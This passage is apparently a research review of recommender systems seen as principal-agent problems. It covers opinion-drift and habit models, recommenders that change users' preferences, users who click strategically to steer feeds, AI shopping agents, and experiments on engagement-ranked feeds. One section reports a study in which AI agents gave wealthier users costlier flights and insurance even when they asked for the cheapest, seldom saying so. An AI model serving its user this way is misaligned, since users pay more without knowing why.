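With α = 0.25 and β = 0.2, a user who starts at −1 and always clicks on items at +1 moves to 0.10 after one click and settles at 0.375. Few real opinions change this quickly, but these values make the effects easy to see. The table compares three ways of using the platform, in blocks of eight recommendations. The user's utility is half the share of recommendations clicked minus half the distance between their final and original opinions.

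| Policy | Clicks per block in the long run | Opinion at the end of a block | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always click | 8 | 0.375 | −0.19 |
| Halve the clicks after each block | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Cut clicks by 3 whenever the opinion has moved by 0.1 or more | 2 | −0.99 | 0.12 |

The adaptive user does best, partly because of when the model measures opinions. Two clicks at the start of each block move the user's opinion to about 0.32, on the other side of the issue, before six ignored recommendations bring it back. The policy also requires people to remember their old opinions and regard any movement away from them as a loss. Someone whose views have changed gradually may believe the new ones are right.

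Drift models also differ on which content polarises people. In *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (2026), a feed that matches each person's current opinion pushes a simulated population towards the extremes, and occasional content from elsewhere prevents this. In Kasirzadeh and Evans' simulation, content from the other side polarises people. Each conclusion follows from the rule chosen for updating opinions, so a platform cannot use either model to decide whether to show more opposing views. *Polarization Dynamics under Algorithmic Recommendations in LLM-based Online Social Networks* (2026) adds that such rules leave out how people influence one another through language.

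### Habits learned from a feed

In Livella, Bolis and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Problematic Social Media Use through Paired Recommender Systems with Contrasting Objectives*, the feed teaches habits. Their simulated user values each action at

β × planned value + (1 − β) × habitual value.

The planned value of an action accounts for its consequences, while the habitual value reflects how rewarding the action has been. The weight on planning is β. If opening an app has a planned value of −1 and a habitual value of 2, and doing nothing is worth 0, a user with β = 0.3 values opening the app at 1.1 and opens it. A user with β = 0.8 values opening it at −0.4 and does not. The habitual value changes as the user learns from the feed, whereas moreishness is fixed in Kleinberg and colleagues' model.

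Livella and colleagues compare a recommender that only maximises engagement with one that has two parts. One part receives a reward when the user accepts a recommendation, and the other receives a reward when the user avoids content and a penalty for prolonged use. They ran 200 simulations of 100,000 steps for each type of user.

When most content was highly addictive, the engagement maximiser led most users into compulsive use. The two-part system reduced this, but many users eventually left. Results improved when the engagement part learned more slowly, and again when both parts learned from every interaction. More users then alternated between the app and healthier activities. Livella and colleagues report that the final design reduced addiction-like behaviour without sacrificing engagement. This result is encouraging, but the simulated users chose among only three kinds of action, and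 their environment was designed to include a balanced way of using the app.

### Evidence from a deployed system

A field experiment on one of China's largest short-video platforms shows that a small change to a feed can have lasting effects. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) studies a 2022 campaign in which 28 celebrities recorded short videos telling viewers to go to sleep. For a random 10% of users, the platform raised the ranking scores of these videos between 1 and 5 a.m., until one had appeared in the user's feed. The researchers followed 100,000 of these users and 100,000 others.

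The campaign increased late-night use by 14.75% and total use by 2.18%. The increase lasted for weeks after the campaign ended. Luo and colleagues think the recommender had been showing some people too little celebrity content to discover that they liked it. These people's responses to the reminders supplied the missing data, and the system then recommended more celebrity videos.

On this account, the system's estimate of users' tastes changed without any change in the tastes themselves. The experiment is good evidence that brief exposure can alter later recommendations on a real platform, but not of user tampering, since people planned the campaign and expected it to reduce use.

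It is hard to tell from clicks alone whether a recommendation system helped a user discover a taste or induced it. The distinction may not be sharp, because people often learn what they like by trying it. *How do you know you won't like it if you've (never) tried* (2026) models consumers who are unsure of their own preferences and learn about them only from what a provider offers.

A platform could test whether its recommender changes users' preferences by randomly assigning people to a one-step or a long-horizon recommender for several months, then asking both groups to rate the same unfamiliar items. The items need to be the same because the groups' feeds could differ for reasons other than changed preferences. Some people will have followed new accounts, and others may have clicked strategically to retrain the recommender.

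### Whose preferences should count

Such a test could show that tastes had changed, but not whether the change was good for the user. If users are the principals, the agent can alter the principal's standard of success, so a survey taken afterwards records the views of a user whose tastes have already changed. Users' threat to leave also weakens, because someone who has come to love item B does not want to leave.

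Carroll and colleagues' 2024 paper gives the example of Bob, whom a recommender could turn into a conspiracy theorist. At first Bob would rate a conspiracy theory recommendation at −100, but once converted he would rate each later one at 100. If leaving him alone scores 0, converting him produces a higher total after three periods. The original Bob would want the system never to show him conspiracy theories, while the converted Bob would want it to always show them, so no policy is best by both standards.

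They compare eight answers to the question of whose preferences should count. The table applies each answer to items A and B, using the earlier values for the user's initial tastes. Under the changed tastes, B is worth 0.9 in each period and A is worth 0.1. Without the recommender, the user would see A and keep their initial tastes.

| Preferences that count | Main objection | Item chosen |
|---|---|---|
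| The user's at each moment | Rewards making people easier to please | B |
| The user's at the end | Rewards winning over the final judge by any means | B |
| The user's at the start | Can prevent people from changing their minds | A |
| Those the user would have developed without the system | Gives up on helping people improve on that path | A |
| The user's at each moment, but the system may not alter their natural development | May permit almost no action | A |
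| The user's at the next step only | Still rewards clickbait and makes the system less capable | A |
| A set that someone has judged to be correct | Someone has to make that judgement | Depends on the set |
| Every set the user could come to have, all of which must rate the result at least as highly as having no system | One dissenting set can block any action | A |

The majority for A does little to show that the system should always choose A. Suppose item B is a language lesson that the user finds dull at first but later comes to love. The numbers could be the same, yet a system that always chose A would seem to be failing the user. Carroll and colleagues make the same point about Bob, that a different story can make the influence seem desirable without changing the mathematics.

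A system that uses people's initial preferences may still change people. In another of their examples, Derek dreams of becoming a poet but would hate being one. A system that serves his original ambition pushes him into poetry and keeps him there, even though he now rates every period at −10.

The natural path is hard to define, though it is an appealing compromise. In Carroll and colleagues' 2022 simulation, users who received random recommendations drifted from their original tastes in the opposite direction from users of the long-horizon system. A random feed therefore also influences tastes, and it is unclear why its effects should be the standard. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes limits on the speed and total amount of change relative to a baseline, and accepts that the right baseline depends on a person's culture and stage of development. Such limits would reduce the damage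 from a bad recommender, but they would restrict a system that leads users to language lessons as much as one that leads them to conspiracy theories.

The most cautious answer is to allow influence only if every possible version of the user would approve of it. This rules out converting Bob, and it would rule out the language lessons if the original user preferred A. A platform that followed this rule strictly might have to leave many people's feeds alone.

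Part of the difficulty is that these measures score only what the user sees. People also have wishes about their own tastes, and someone who signs up for a Spanish course may well want to start enjoying Spanish films. Carroll and colleagues suggest extending their model to score changes in preferences directly. A platform could ask people which changes they would welcome and ask again afterward. Matching answers would be better evidence than either answer alone, although the feed would have helped shape the second one.

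## Users who steer the algorithm, and AI agents that do it for them

Many users know that a recommender infers their preferences from their clicks, so they choose what to click partly to influence what they will see next. Such a user acts as a principal who can instruct their agent, the recommender, only through behaviour.

### Clicks as messages

*Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* (Cen, Ilyas and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes naive users from strategic ones. A naive user responds to each item in the way they enjoy most at that moment. A strategic user maximises total enjoyment over a series of recommendations, based on a belief about how the algorithm uses their behaviour. This belief affects what the user does even if it is wrong.

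*Recommending to Strategic Users* (Haupt, Hadfield-Menell and Podimata, 2023) models users' steering of the algorithm as a game. The platform first commits to a rule for turning viewing records into recommendations. A new user who knows the rule then chooses what to watch from a trial selection, and the platform applies the rule to those choices to decide what to recommend from then on. The platform wants the same thing as the user, so any harm comes from poor measurement, not conflicting aims.

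In a simplified example, most new users like football, and a few also like opera. An enjoyable clip is worth 1 and a dull one −0.5. After the trial, an opera fan values the standard feed at 1 and the opera feed at 3. The platform gives the standard feed to anyone who watched football but no opera, and the opera feed to everyone else. The table shows an opera fan's options.

| Trial selection | What the fan watches | Total value |
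|---|---|---|
| Football and a dull opera clip | Football only | 2 |
| Football and a dull opera clip | Both | 3.5 |
| Football and a dull opera clip | Neither | 3 |
| Football only | Football | 2 |
| Football only | Nothing | 3 |

A naive opera fan would watch the football and skip the dull opera clip, while a strategic one watches any opera on offer, even if it is dull, and skips the football when there is none. In the platform's data, opera fans then appear to enjoy even dull opera and to care less about football than they do.

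Haupt and colleagues find the same pattern in their model, where users exaggerate how they differ from other groups and members of a minority may avoid mainstream content they like. They also prove that, with two types of user, each member of an exaggerating group would do at least as well if the others in the group watched only what they enjoyed. When a group exaggerates, the platform comes to expect extreme behaviour from its members and is more likely to misclassify one with moderate habits.

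They suggest three remedies. The platform can assume that minorities are larger than its data indicate, although it will then misjudge more of the majority. It can choose trial content that people enjoy more or that separates their tastes better. Or it can promise to ignore views of widely liked content. In the example, this promise would let opera fans watch football freely. But if the trial contained no opera, the platform would have no evidence of their tastes and would give them the standard feed, so their total would fall from 3 to 2.

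### How common strategic behaviour is

Surveys suggest that most users behave strategically, contrary to what Boutilier and colleagues expect. In a survey of 100 American TikTok users by Haupt and colleagues, about 60% said they did something to influence their future feed. Nearly 30% said they would watch a wider range of content if TikTok offered a private mode that did not affect recommendations.

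Cen and colleagues tested actual behaviour with a music player they had built. They recruited 750 people and analysed data from 657, each of whom listened to songs in two five-minute sessions. The researchers told half of the participants that they would receive personal recommendations at the end. Before the second session, they told some participants that the algorithm would give more weight to likes and dislikes, told others that it would give more weight to listening time, and gave the rest no information. The player chose every song at random, so differences in the recommendations could not explain differences in behaviour.

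People who believed that likes and dislikes mattered most used them on an average of 11.7 songs, compared with 6.4 for those who believed that listening time mattered most. People who expected recommendations gave 3.6 more likes and dislikes than the others and skipped three more songs within the first five seconds. They seem to have given up some listening pleasure to provide more information.

Some participants may have done what they thought the researchers wanted, especially after hearing that likes mattered. That is less likely to explain the effect of promising recommendations, because the promise did not mention any particular action and each participant heard only one version of the study's purpose. The experiment does not show how often people behave this way on real platforms, where they have to guess how the algorithm works. About 47% of participants described behaving this way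 when asked in a follow-up question, but ChatGPT classified the answers, and its estimates varied widely between runs.

This matters for platforms because they use behaviour to judge their algorithms. If a new feed receives more likes, users may prefer it, or they may be working harder to correct it. One participant in the music experiment clicked "like" on a Blink-182 song they hated because they wanted to hear more punk. Publishing ranking weights, as X has done, could encourage this. Once users know a signal counts for a lot, they have a reason to use it deliberately, and it may no longer mean what it did when engineers chose the weight.

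Strategic behaviour by users can benefit the platform. *User Strategization and Trustworthy Algorithms* (2023) gives an example in which a user avoids clicking on a few untypical comedy videos they would enjoy, so that the platform does not misjudge their general taste. Both end up better off than if the user had been naive.

Users also try to influence what other people see. *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (2025) reports a survey in which 32 of 100 people had deliberately interacted with or avoided content for this purpose. A click made to promote a neglected creator is weak evidence of what the user wants to watch.

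### How far ahead a user must look

Shirali (2025), in *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, studies what a user must do to align an engagement-maximising algorithm with their interests. As in Kleinberg and colleagues' model, the user has two sides. Here the reflective side decides whether to start on an item, and the impulsive side determines how long the session lasts. Users move first, choosing how often to accept each kind of content. The algorithm has enough data to infer these habits and responds with the recommendations that keep users engaged longest.

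One of Shirali's examples is a person who wants calm music while working but is also a fan of a singer whose songs are distracting. Suppose each recommendation of calm music is worth 1 and keeps the person listening for 5 songs, while each recommendation of the singer is worth 0.8 and lasts for 10 songs. Most other users prefer the singer, so the platform recommends the singer by default.

A user who always accepts gets 0.8 each time. A user who refuses once gets nothing that time, but the refusal reveals what they want, and they get 1 every time afterwards. For a user with a discount factor of γ, refusing is better if

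γ × 1/(1 − γ) > 0.8/(1 − γ),

which means that γ must exceed 0.8. Shirali expresses this as a horizon, 1/(1 − γ), which is roughly the number of recommendations the user takes into account. If r(b) is the value of the more rewarding content and r(a) is the value of the more tempting content, the user needs

horizon > r(b) ÷ [r(b) − r(a)].

Here the horizon must exceed 5 recommendations. Over 50 recommendations, a user who refuses once gains 49, while a user with a shorter horizon always accepts and gains 40. The algorithm has aligned the second user with its own objective, even though the user moved first.

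The required horizon is longest when the two kinds of content are almost equally rewarding. If the singer were worth 0.95, the user would have to look 20 recommendations ahead. The loss from each recommendation would be small, but it would recur for as long as the user kept accepting them.

A small, costly signal reduces this burden. Suppose the platform adds a "not what I want" button that takes 0.1 worth of effort to press. The user can now press it and still accept the singer just under half the time. Any more than that and the singer, who holds the user twice as long, would still be the more profitable recommendation. The user gets about 0.5 × 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.3 while sending the message, instead of nothing. With f for the highest rate of acceptance that still discourages the algorithm and c for the cost of the signal, the condition becomes

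horizon > [r(b) − f × r(a) + c] ÷ [r(b) − r(a)],

and the required horizon falls from 5 to 3.5. The button works because it separates telling the algorithm something from giving up the content. In this example, it would stop helping if it cost 0.4 or more, since the user could then do as well by refusing.

Users also have less steering to do when many others share their aims. If enough users like calm music while working, and the algorithm correctly predicts that they would refuse the singer, it recommends calm music from the start and nobody has to refuse anything. Most of the steering is therefore left to people with unusual aims.

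Shirali assumes that the algorithm knows users' habits, and that users know what each kind of content is worth to them and keep to their plans. Someone who resolves to refuse the singer but gives in when the song comes on signals to the algorithm the opposite of what they intended.

### What platforms let users say

Users of short-video apps often talk of "training" the algorithm, and some feel that it "knows" them. *The Principal–Agent Problem in User–Algorithm Interactions* examines both ideas by simulating a negotiation between a rational user, as principal, and a recommender, as agent. The two ideas may be connected, since a feed that responds quickly to training could seem to know a user well even if it has learned only what the user has just shown it.

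TikTok's "Not Interested" button resembles the costly signal in Shirali's model. *When 'For You' Isn't For You* (Kaplan, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested the button with automated accounts. The researchers first trained accounts to receive videos about cooking, fitness or sports betting, then made copies with identical viewing histories. Some copies skipped every video, while others watched videos on the topic and then marked them "Not Interested". After 200 videos, the researchers had some accounts start watching the topic again without pressing the button. They ran the experiment five times for each topic.

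Both methods reduced the unwanted content, and the button was usually more effective, even though the accounts that used it had watched the videos first. This fits the idea that a signal can let people express a preference without giving up the content. But TikTok puts the button in the "Share" menu or behind a long press, so many users may never find it.

When accounts stopped objecting to a topic and resumed watching it, the topic often came to dominate their feeds again, more so for cooking and fitness than for sports betting. This suits someone who has changed their mind, but not someone who is trying to give up fitness videos and has a weak moment. The button apparently lets users change what the system shows now, but not request a change that outlasts a lapse.

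Instagram's "Your Algorithm" lets users state some preferences directly. It lists topics the system has inferred from their activity, and they can edit the list to say what they like and don't like. Instagram first tested it on Reels, its short videos, in October 2025, then extended it to the Explore feed in April 2026 and the main feed in June, according to Hutchinson's *Instagram extends Your Algorithm to the main feed* (2026).

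A list of topics saves users from having to signal their preferences through what they watch, but it corrects only some kinds of mistakes. For example, a user can ask for more cooking videos, but not for cooking videos that are easy to stop watching.

*Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026) notes that most existing tools for controlling feeds remove content. Newer ones let people design the ranking. Users of the social network Bluesky, for example, can build feeds from topics, keywords, authors and emotional signals. *Improving social media for democratic discourse* (2026) proposes letting users instruct a recommender in ordinary language, so that feeds reflect conscious goals and not just habits. The person in Shirali's example could then ask for calm music until five o'clock, though the platform would still decide how much weight to give the request.

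### AI agents that choose among platforms

An AI agent could compare several platforms on the user's behalf, which would make it less important for any one platform to serve the user's interests. Sun (2026), in *A Position Paper on Recommender Systems in the Era of Autonomous Agents*, expects this to happen mainly with purchases. A laptop is equally useful whoever chose it, but people have to watch a film themselves to enjoy it. Agents can still filter and schedule what people watch, so they have a role in content feeds, though a more limited one.

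Platforms will then compete to persuade software. Zheng, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Toward User-Centered Agentic Recommendation*, model this competition and ask when it leaves users better off than staying with one platform. In each round, every platform offers the user's AI agent one item. The item has a true relevance r, between 0 and 1, but the platform can exaggerate, and reports

reported relevance = r + λ(1 − r).

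If λ is 0 the report is honest, and if λ is 1 the platform claims perfect relevance. The AI agent subtracts a correction based on the platform's past overstatement, and tends to choose the item with the highest result, with some randomness. After the user has consumed the item, the agent learns its true relevance and updates the correction for that platform:

new correction = old correction + η × (latest overstatement − old correction).

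The learning rate η determines how much the latest experience counts. The agent learns nothing about items it did not choose.

Suppose a user's original platform always offers items worth 0.6, and two others offer items worth 0.8 and 0.3. All three claim a relevance of 1. Without corrections, the agent cannot tell them apart and chooses at random, so the user gets 0.57 on average, less than the 0.6 from staying with the original platform. Zheng and colleagues prove that without corrections, it is an equilibrium for every platform to claim perfect relevance.

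With η = 1, one experience of each platform sets the corrections at 0.4, 0.2 and 0.7. The agent now ranks the platforms correctly, although all three still exaggerate as much as possible. If the randomness in its choices, ν, is 0.1, it picks the best platform 88% of the time and the user gets 0.77 on average.

The main theorem gives a minimum for the user's average gain over staying with the original platform:

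average gain ≥ G − nΨ/T − δ/(2ν).

G is what the average gain would be if the agent knew every item's true relevance but still chose with the same randomness. The second term is the gain lost by checking n platforms over T rounds, and Ψ is at most 1 when η = 1. The last term allows for changes in overstatement, and δ is the most that any platform's overstatement can vary for a given user. The table shows how many rounds the example needs before the theorem guarantees that the user has not lost by leaving the original platform.

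| Platforms | Variation in overstatement, δ | Rounds needed |
|---|---|---|
| The three in the example | 0 | 18 |
| The three in the example | 0.02 | 41 |
| The three in the example | 0.04 | No guarantee |
| The same three and 27 more worth 0.3 | 0 | 277 |

Extra platforms can therefore delay the benefit, because the agent has to try each one to find out that it is poor. The limit on variation is also hard to meet. A platform that always claims perfect relevance overstates by 1 − r, so its overstatement varies with the quality of its items, and few real catalogues would be consistent enough to stay within 0.02.

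The guarantee gives sufficient conditions, so users may gain even when those conditions aren't met. Zheng and colleagues simulated 128 users and up to 32 platforms over 4,096 rounds, as platforms learned how much to exaggerate. In a synthetic market, users without corrections did worse on average than on their original platforms. With corrections, users gained 0.048 on average, though about a third still did worse.

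The researchers built a second market by dividing Amazon data on musical instruments into virtual platforms. Corrections helped again, but not enough to show a clear gain over staying on the original platform. With 16 platforms, the best item available was only 0.039 better than the original platform's, compared with 0.178 in the synthetic market, and the randomness in the agent's choices more than offset that advantage. An AI agent that chooses among platforms is therefore most useful when the platforms differ substantially.

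Restricting what platforms may claim could reduce the need to learn from bad experiences. *Breaking User-Centric Agency* (Gong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies a recommender in which language models write a promotion for each item. Restricting the promotions to attributes that a catalogue could verify reduced strong exaggeration to 0.5% on one dataset and 2% on another. The restricted promotions kept about 90% of the accuracy improvement that the unrestricted ones had brought.

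### A second agency problem

Zheng and colleagues assume the AI agent serves its user faithfully. But delegating to an agent creates a new principal-agent relationship, in which the user may not know what options the agent saw or why it chose the one it did. Sun gives the example of a user who asks for a reliable laptop for work. The agent might buy the cheapest one with decent reviews and ignore preferences about weight or appearance that the user never mentioned.

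Telling the agent more about the user can cause other problems, though it seems the obvious remedy. In *Et Tu, Brute?*, Priyanshu, Vijay and colleagues (2026) ran 325,000 trials in which AI agents recommended flights, health insurance or doctoral programmes in computer science. They tested 13 models from four families. Each agent chose from a fixed list of 200 options for one of 32 invented users, who differed in their finances, employment, health, recent life events and neighbourhood. The requests did not mention money, except when the researchers were testing an instruction about price or quality. Depending on the condition, the agent had no personal information, a full profile, a profile with one category blocked, or access to the user's emails.

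Eight of the 13 models recommended more expensive options to wealthier users in every kind of decision that produced enough valid results. The table shows the average difference for three models with access to the full profile.

| Model | Flight | Health insurance, per month |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $198 | $284 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | $177 | $217 |
| GPT-5.5 | $92 | $122 |

Agents with personal information about the user recommended wealthy users flights that cost $85 more, and poorer users flights that cost $51 less, than an agent that knew nothing about the user. Flight prices still differed when the agents had no profile and had to infer wealth from a full inbox, but the difference was on average about a third as large as with direct access to the profile.

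These differences do not by themselves show that the agents failed their users. A wealthy traveller may well prefer a direct flight in a better seat, and a good human assistant might assume so. The evidence of failure is stronger where users asked for the cheapest flight. In those cases, Gemini 2.5 Flash recommended flights averaging $336 to wealthy users and $128 to poorer ones. For GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.8, the difference was only about $20. The agents rarely mentioned weighing price against anything else, so users who saw only the recommendations would have had little reason to suspect a problem.

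Nobody paid these agents to sell expensive tickets. Priyanshu and colleagues suggest that the models may interpret "cheapest" relative to their estimate of what the user can comfortably afford. If so, the cause is closer to bad measurement than to a conflict of aims, though the user pays the higher price either way. If the developer earned commission on sales, the agent would have both problems.

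Hiding financial information from the agents removed most of the difference. Hiding other categories usually did not, and sometimes increased it, by up to 40% for insurance, perhaps because the agents relied more on the remaining financial details. A user who blocks access to employment records but leaves bank emails readable may therefore gain nothing.

The users and the lists of options were artificial, and each trial involved a single request. The users were also either clearly wealthy or clearly struggling. Real people's finances are less clear-cut, so the differences may be smaller in practice, but a long-term assistant would have more information about its user, which could make them larger.

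A numerical price limit worked better than asking for the cheapest option. It brought the difference close to zero for most of the capable models, though not for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The limit leaves less to interpretation, but users need some idea of what the options cost to set a useful one, and that is part of what they wanted the agent to find out.

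## What experiments on engagement-ranked feeds found

The models show how engagement can diverge from what users value, but not how far it diverges on a real feed. Most experiments on this question compare an engagement-ranked feed with a chronological one. Some measure whether people value the posts the ranking picks, which bears on user utility. Others measure political attitudes, which affect everyone in a society, including people who don't use the app.

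### What users thought of their own feeds

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) reports an early direct test of engagement ranking with 806 American Twitter users. In February 2023, a browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking would have shown each person, and the researchers retrieved the ten newest tweets from accounts that person followed. Participants then rated both sets of tweets, mixed in random order. For each tweet, they reported what emotions its author seemed to express, how it made them feel, and whether they wanted to see tweets like it. If they considered a tweet political, they also answered questions about its politics.

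The table gives the average difference between the engagement-ranked tweets and the chronological ones, in standard deviations (a measure of how widely ratings vary).

| Measure | Difference |
|---|---|
| Anger the author expressed, all tweets | 0.47 |
| Anger the author expressed, political tweets | 0.75 |
| Anger the reader felt, all tweets | 0.27 |
| Anger the reader felt, political tweets | 0.37 |
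| Partisanship | 0.24 |
| Hostility towards a political out-group | 0.24 |
| Reader's view of the other political side | −0.17 |
| Reader's view of their own side | 0.08 |
| Wish to see tweets like this one, all tweets | 0.06 |
| Wish to see tweets like this one, political tweets | −0.18 |

If ratings followed a bell curve, a difference of 0.47 would put the average engagement-ranked tweet above 68% of the chronological ones. A difference of 0.24 would put it above 59%, and a difference of 0.06 above only 52%.

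Twitter's internal tests had found that people spent more time on the site with the engagement-ranked feed. But survey participants rated its tweets only slightly better overall, and they rated its political tweets worse. Kleinberg and colleagues' model predicts this kind of gap when content is moreish. The survey cannot show that impulse was the cause, though, because some people may enjoy angry political tweets and be reluctant to say so.

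Milli and colleagues expected the engagement-ranked tweets to leave readers happier and less angry, because platforms test how their ranking affects retention. Readers did feel happier, but they also felt more anger, sadness and anxiety, the other three emotions in the survey. Any retention tests Twitter ran had not stopped its ranking from showing tweets that made people angry.

Giving users what they say they want would not necessarily improve political life. Milli and colleagues also re-sorted each person's set of about twenty tweets by that person's own ratings and kept the top ten. The resulting feed was less angry and less partisan than Twitter's, but mainly because it contained fewer tweets from the other political side and fewer attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side remained about as common. The pool of tweets was small, and about half of it came from Twitter's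 ranking, so a larger pool might have included civil tweets from the other side that readers would welcome.

The participants were younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in a national survey. They also rated every tweet, whereas people normally scroll past many of them.

### Chronological feeds during the 2020 election

A tweet may lower a reader's opinion of the other party for less than a day. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) looked for more lasting effects. From October to December 2020, they gave some Facebook and Instagram users chronological feeds and left the others with the usual ranking. About 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users took part, according to Princeton SPIA's *Social Media, Polarization, and the 2020 Presidential Election* (2023).

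People with chronological feeds spent substantially less time on both platforms, though this alone does not show whether they were better or worse off. They saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources. On Facebook, they also saw more content from moderate friends and from sources with politically mixed audiences, and less content that was uncivil. The researchers found no significant change in how far apart people were on political issues, in affective polarisation (how much people dislike the other party compared with their own), or in political knowledge.

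Two experiments each changed one part of the Facebook feed. In the first, researchers removed all reshared posts from some people's feeds for three months. These people saw much less political news, including news from untrustworthy sources. Their attitudes did not change, but they knew less about the news, because more of the reshared content came from trustworthy sources than from untrustworthy ones. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (2023) reports the second experiment, which reduced content from like-minded sources by about a third for 23,377 users. The reduction had no measurable effect on eight attitudes, including affective polarisation and belief in false claims.

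A chronological feed changes several things at once, and their effects could cancel out. In this experiment, people saw more untrustworthy content but less incivility, and spent less time on the app. The related experiments make canceling out a less likely explanation, since each changed only one feature of the feed and also found no effect on attitudes. But participants had used the ranked feed before the study began, so the results don't show whether it had already shaped their views.

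Meta researchers worked on the project. Under the agreement, the company could reject a study only for legal, privacy or feasibility reasons, and the academic lead authors had the final say over what they wrote.

### Switching X's algorithm on as well as off

The Meta experiment only took the algorithm away. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) tested switching users to an algorithmic feed as well as away from one, since X let its users choose between an algorithmic and a chronological feed. At the start, 76% of participants were using the algorithmic feed and 24% the chronological one. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of the two feeds and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks in the summer of 2023. A total of 4,965 active American users completed the study.

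The researchers measured the effect of switching feeds by comparing people who switched with people who started on the same feed and stayed on it. The table gives the differences in standard deviations.

| Outcome | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement with X | 0.14 | −0.06 |
| Conservative policy priorities | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| Belief that criminal investigations of Donald Trump were unacceptable | 0.08 | 0.00 |
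| Pro-Kremlin views on the war in Ukraine | 0.12 | 0.01 |
| All policy and news attitudes combined | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| Partisanship and affective polarisation | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Low wellbeing | 0.03 | 0.01 |

The first five effects of switching the algorithm on are statistically significant, but none of the effects of switching it off are. About 25% of the people who switched the algorithm on considered the investigations of Trump unacceptable, compared with about 20% of those who stayed on the chronological feed.

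Sample size does not explain the asymmetry. The estimates for switching off, which showed no effect, come from 3,759 people, while those for switching on come from only 1,206.

Gauthier and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to the accounts people follow. Compared with the chronological feed, the algorithm showed posts from news organisations 58% less often, posts from political activists 27% more often and conservative posts 20% more often. Liberal posts appeared only 3% more often. People who switched the algorithm on became more likely to follow conservative activists, and those accounts would stay in their feeds if they later switched back.

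The researchers checked this by examining what people's chronological feeds would have contained after the seven weeks. Posts from conservative accounts were 60% more common for people who had switched the algorithm on than for those who had not, which implies an increase from about 15% of posts to 24%. People who had used the algorithm for years had presumably made many such choices before the study, so switching it off changed less. The exact figures are uncertain because they come from the few hundred people who installed a browser extension at the end.

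Another possibility is that people who choose a chronological feed respond differently to new content. These users were slightly older, more likely to have a degree and more likely to use X for serious news. The asymmetry remained after the researchers adjusted for such differences, but they could not adjust for unmeasured traits, such as a desire for control. The effects seem to come mostly from Republicans and independents, though the sample is too small to be sure.

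It is also unclear how much of the shift comes from maximising engagement, because the experiment tested X's whole algorithm. The conservative tilt could reflect what people respond to, which would make it a side effect of a proxy objective, or what the company prefers, which would make it a conflict of aims. Gauthier and colleagues cite a study that found a similar tilt on Twitter under its previous owners, which somewhat weakens the second explanation.

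In the experiment, switching the algorithm on made people use X more but did not detectably change their wellbeing. This is only weak evidence about user utility, because general questions about life satisfaction could easily miss a small gain or loss from one feed.

### Replies and values on X

Epstein and colleagues measured people's values, not their anger, and observed feeds without changing them. In August 2026, news coverage of their study nevertheless described X's algorithm as feeding on "ragebait".

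In September and October 2024, 715 American users of X completed a survey about 19 basic values, such as caring, tradition and hedonism. The researchers collected each person's "For You" and "Following" feeds and used a language model to label the values that posts expressed. They then correlated each person's ranking of the values with the order in which the algorithm favoured them. A correlation of 1 means the two orders are the same, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other.

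People's own values correlated moderately with the values in posts from accounts they followed, at 0.30 on average. Their correlation with the values the algorithm promoted was −0.15. The algorithm tended to promote posts about tradition, security and following rules, and to demote posts about caring for others. The table compares this with what people did themselves.

| Compared with users' own values | Democrats | Republicans |
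|---|---|---|
| Posts the algorithm promoted | −0.23 | −0.04 |
| Posts users liked | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Posts users reposted | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Posts users replied to | −0.07 | 0.06 |

Epstein and colleagues suggest a feedback loop in which Democrats reply to posts they object to, X gives replies a heavy weight, and the algorithm then shows them more such posts. This fits the figures, but there is little evidence on replies. The researchers analysed 961 likes, reposts and replies from 149 people. If replies made up 6.8% of these, as they did of engagement overall, there were only about 65 of them. They also call for a causal test.

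Most engagement consisted of likes and reposts, which went to posts that fitted users' values, so Stanford's *How 'For You' feeds amplify outrage* (2026) goes further than the data when it states that users are more likely to engage with content they disagree with. The case against the algorithm is also weaker for Republicans. In a replication, the correlation with promoted content was slightly positive for Republicans, at 0.04, and again clearly negative for Democrats. Gault reported in *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026) that Epstein does not know why the parties differ. X may have more right-wing content, or Democrats may respond more often to posts they dislike.

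The amplification figures come from regressions that pool data across users, so they show that the algorithm favours certain values but are weak evidence that it has learned what provokes each user.

A user can also get utility from a post that expresses values they reject. A voter, for example, may want to read what a rival candidate has promised. Milli and colleagues measured utility more directly by asking people which tweets they wanted to see. The two studies used different measures about a year and a half apart, and both suggest that X's ranking serves users poorly on politics.

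X may have changed its algorithm since then. According to IT之家's *斯坦福大学研究：X平台算法会优先推送“煽动愤怒情绪”的内容，以提高用户互动率* (2026), Nikita Bier, by then the company's former head of product, said that X had adjusted the algorithm and reduced recommendations of anger-inciting content by an order of magnitude.

### When one person's likes change another person's list

On a real platform, each person's likes help decide what others see. The studies of Meta and X could not measure this effect, because most of the people whose behaviour shaped a participant's feed were outside the experiment. In *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization*, D'Ignazi, Fraxanet and colleagues (2026) built the effect into a small news site.

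Researchers first measured how 432 Americans responded to randomly ordered lists of articles. People with strongly left-wing or right-wing views said they would like or share about half of the articles they opened, compared with 30% to 40% for others. People also preferred articles that matched their views and, to a lesser extent, articles near the top. Moving an article up one place made it about 9% more likely to be clicked, so the top article in a list of ten was roughly twice as likely to be clicked as it would have been at the bottom.

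In the main experiment, 1,534 people each chose one article from a list of ten on each of four topics: gender policies, vaccination, immigration and climate change. Their choices changed the order of the list for the next person. Under the neutral rule, each click added 1 to an article's popularity and everyone saw the same list. Under the other rule, a like or share added a further 100, and left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning readers each had a separate list that the other groups did not affect.

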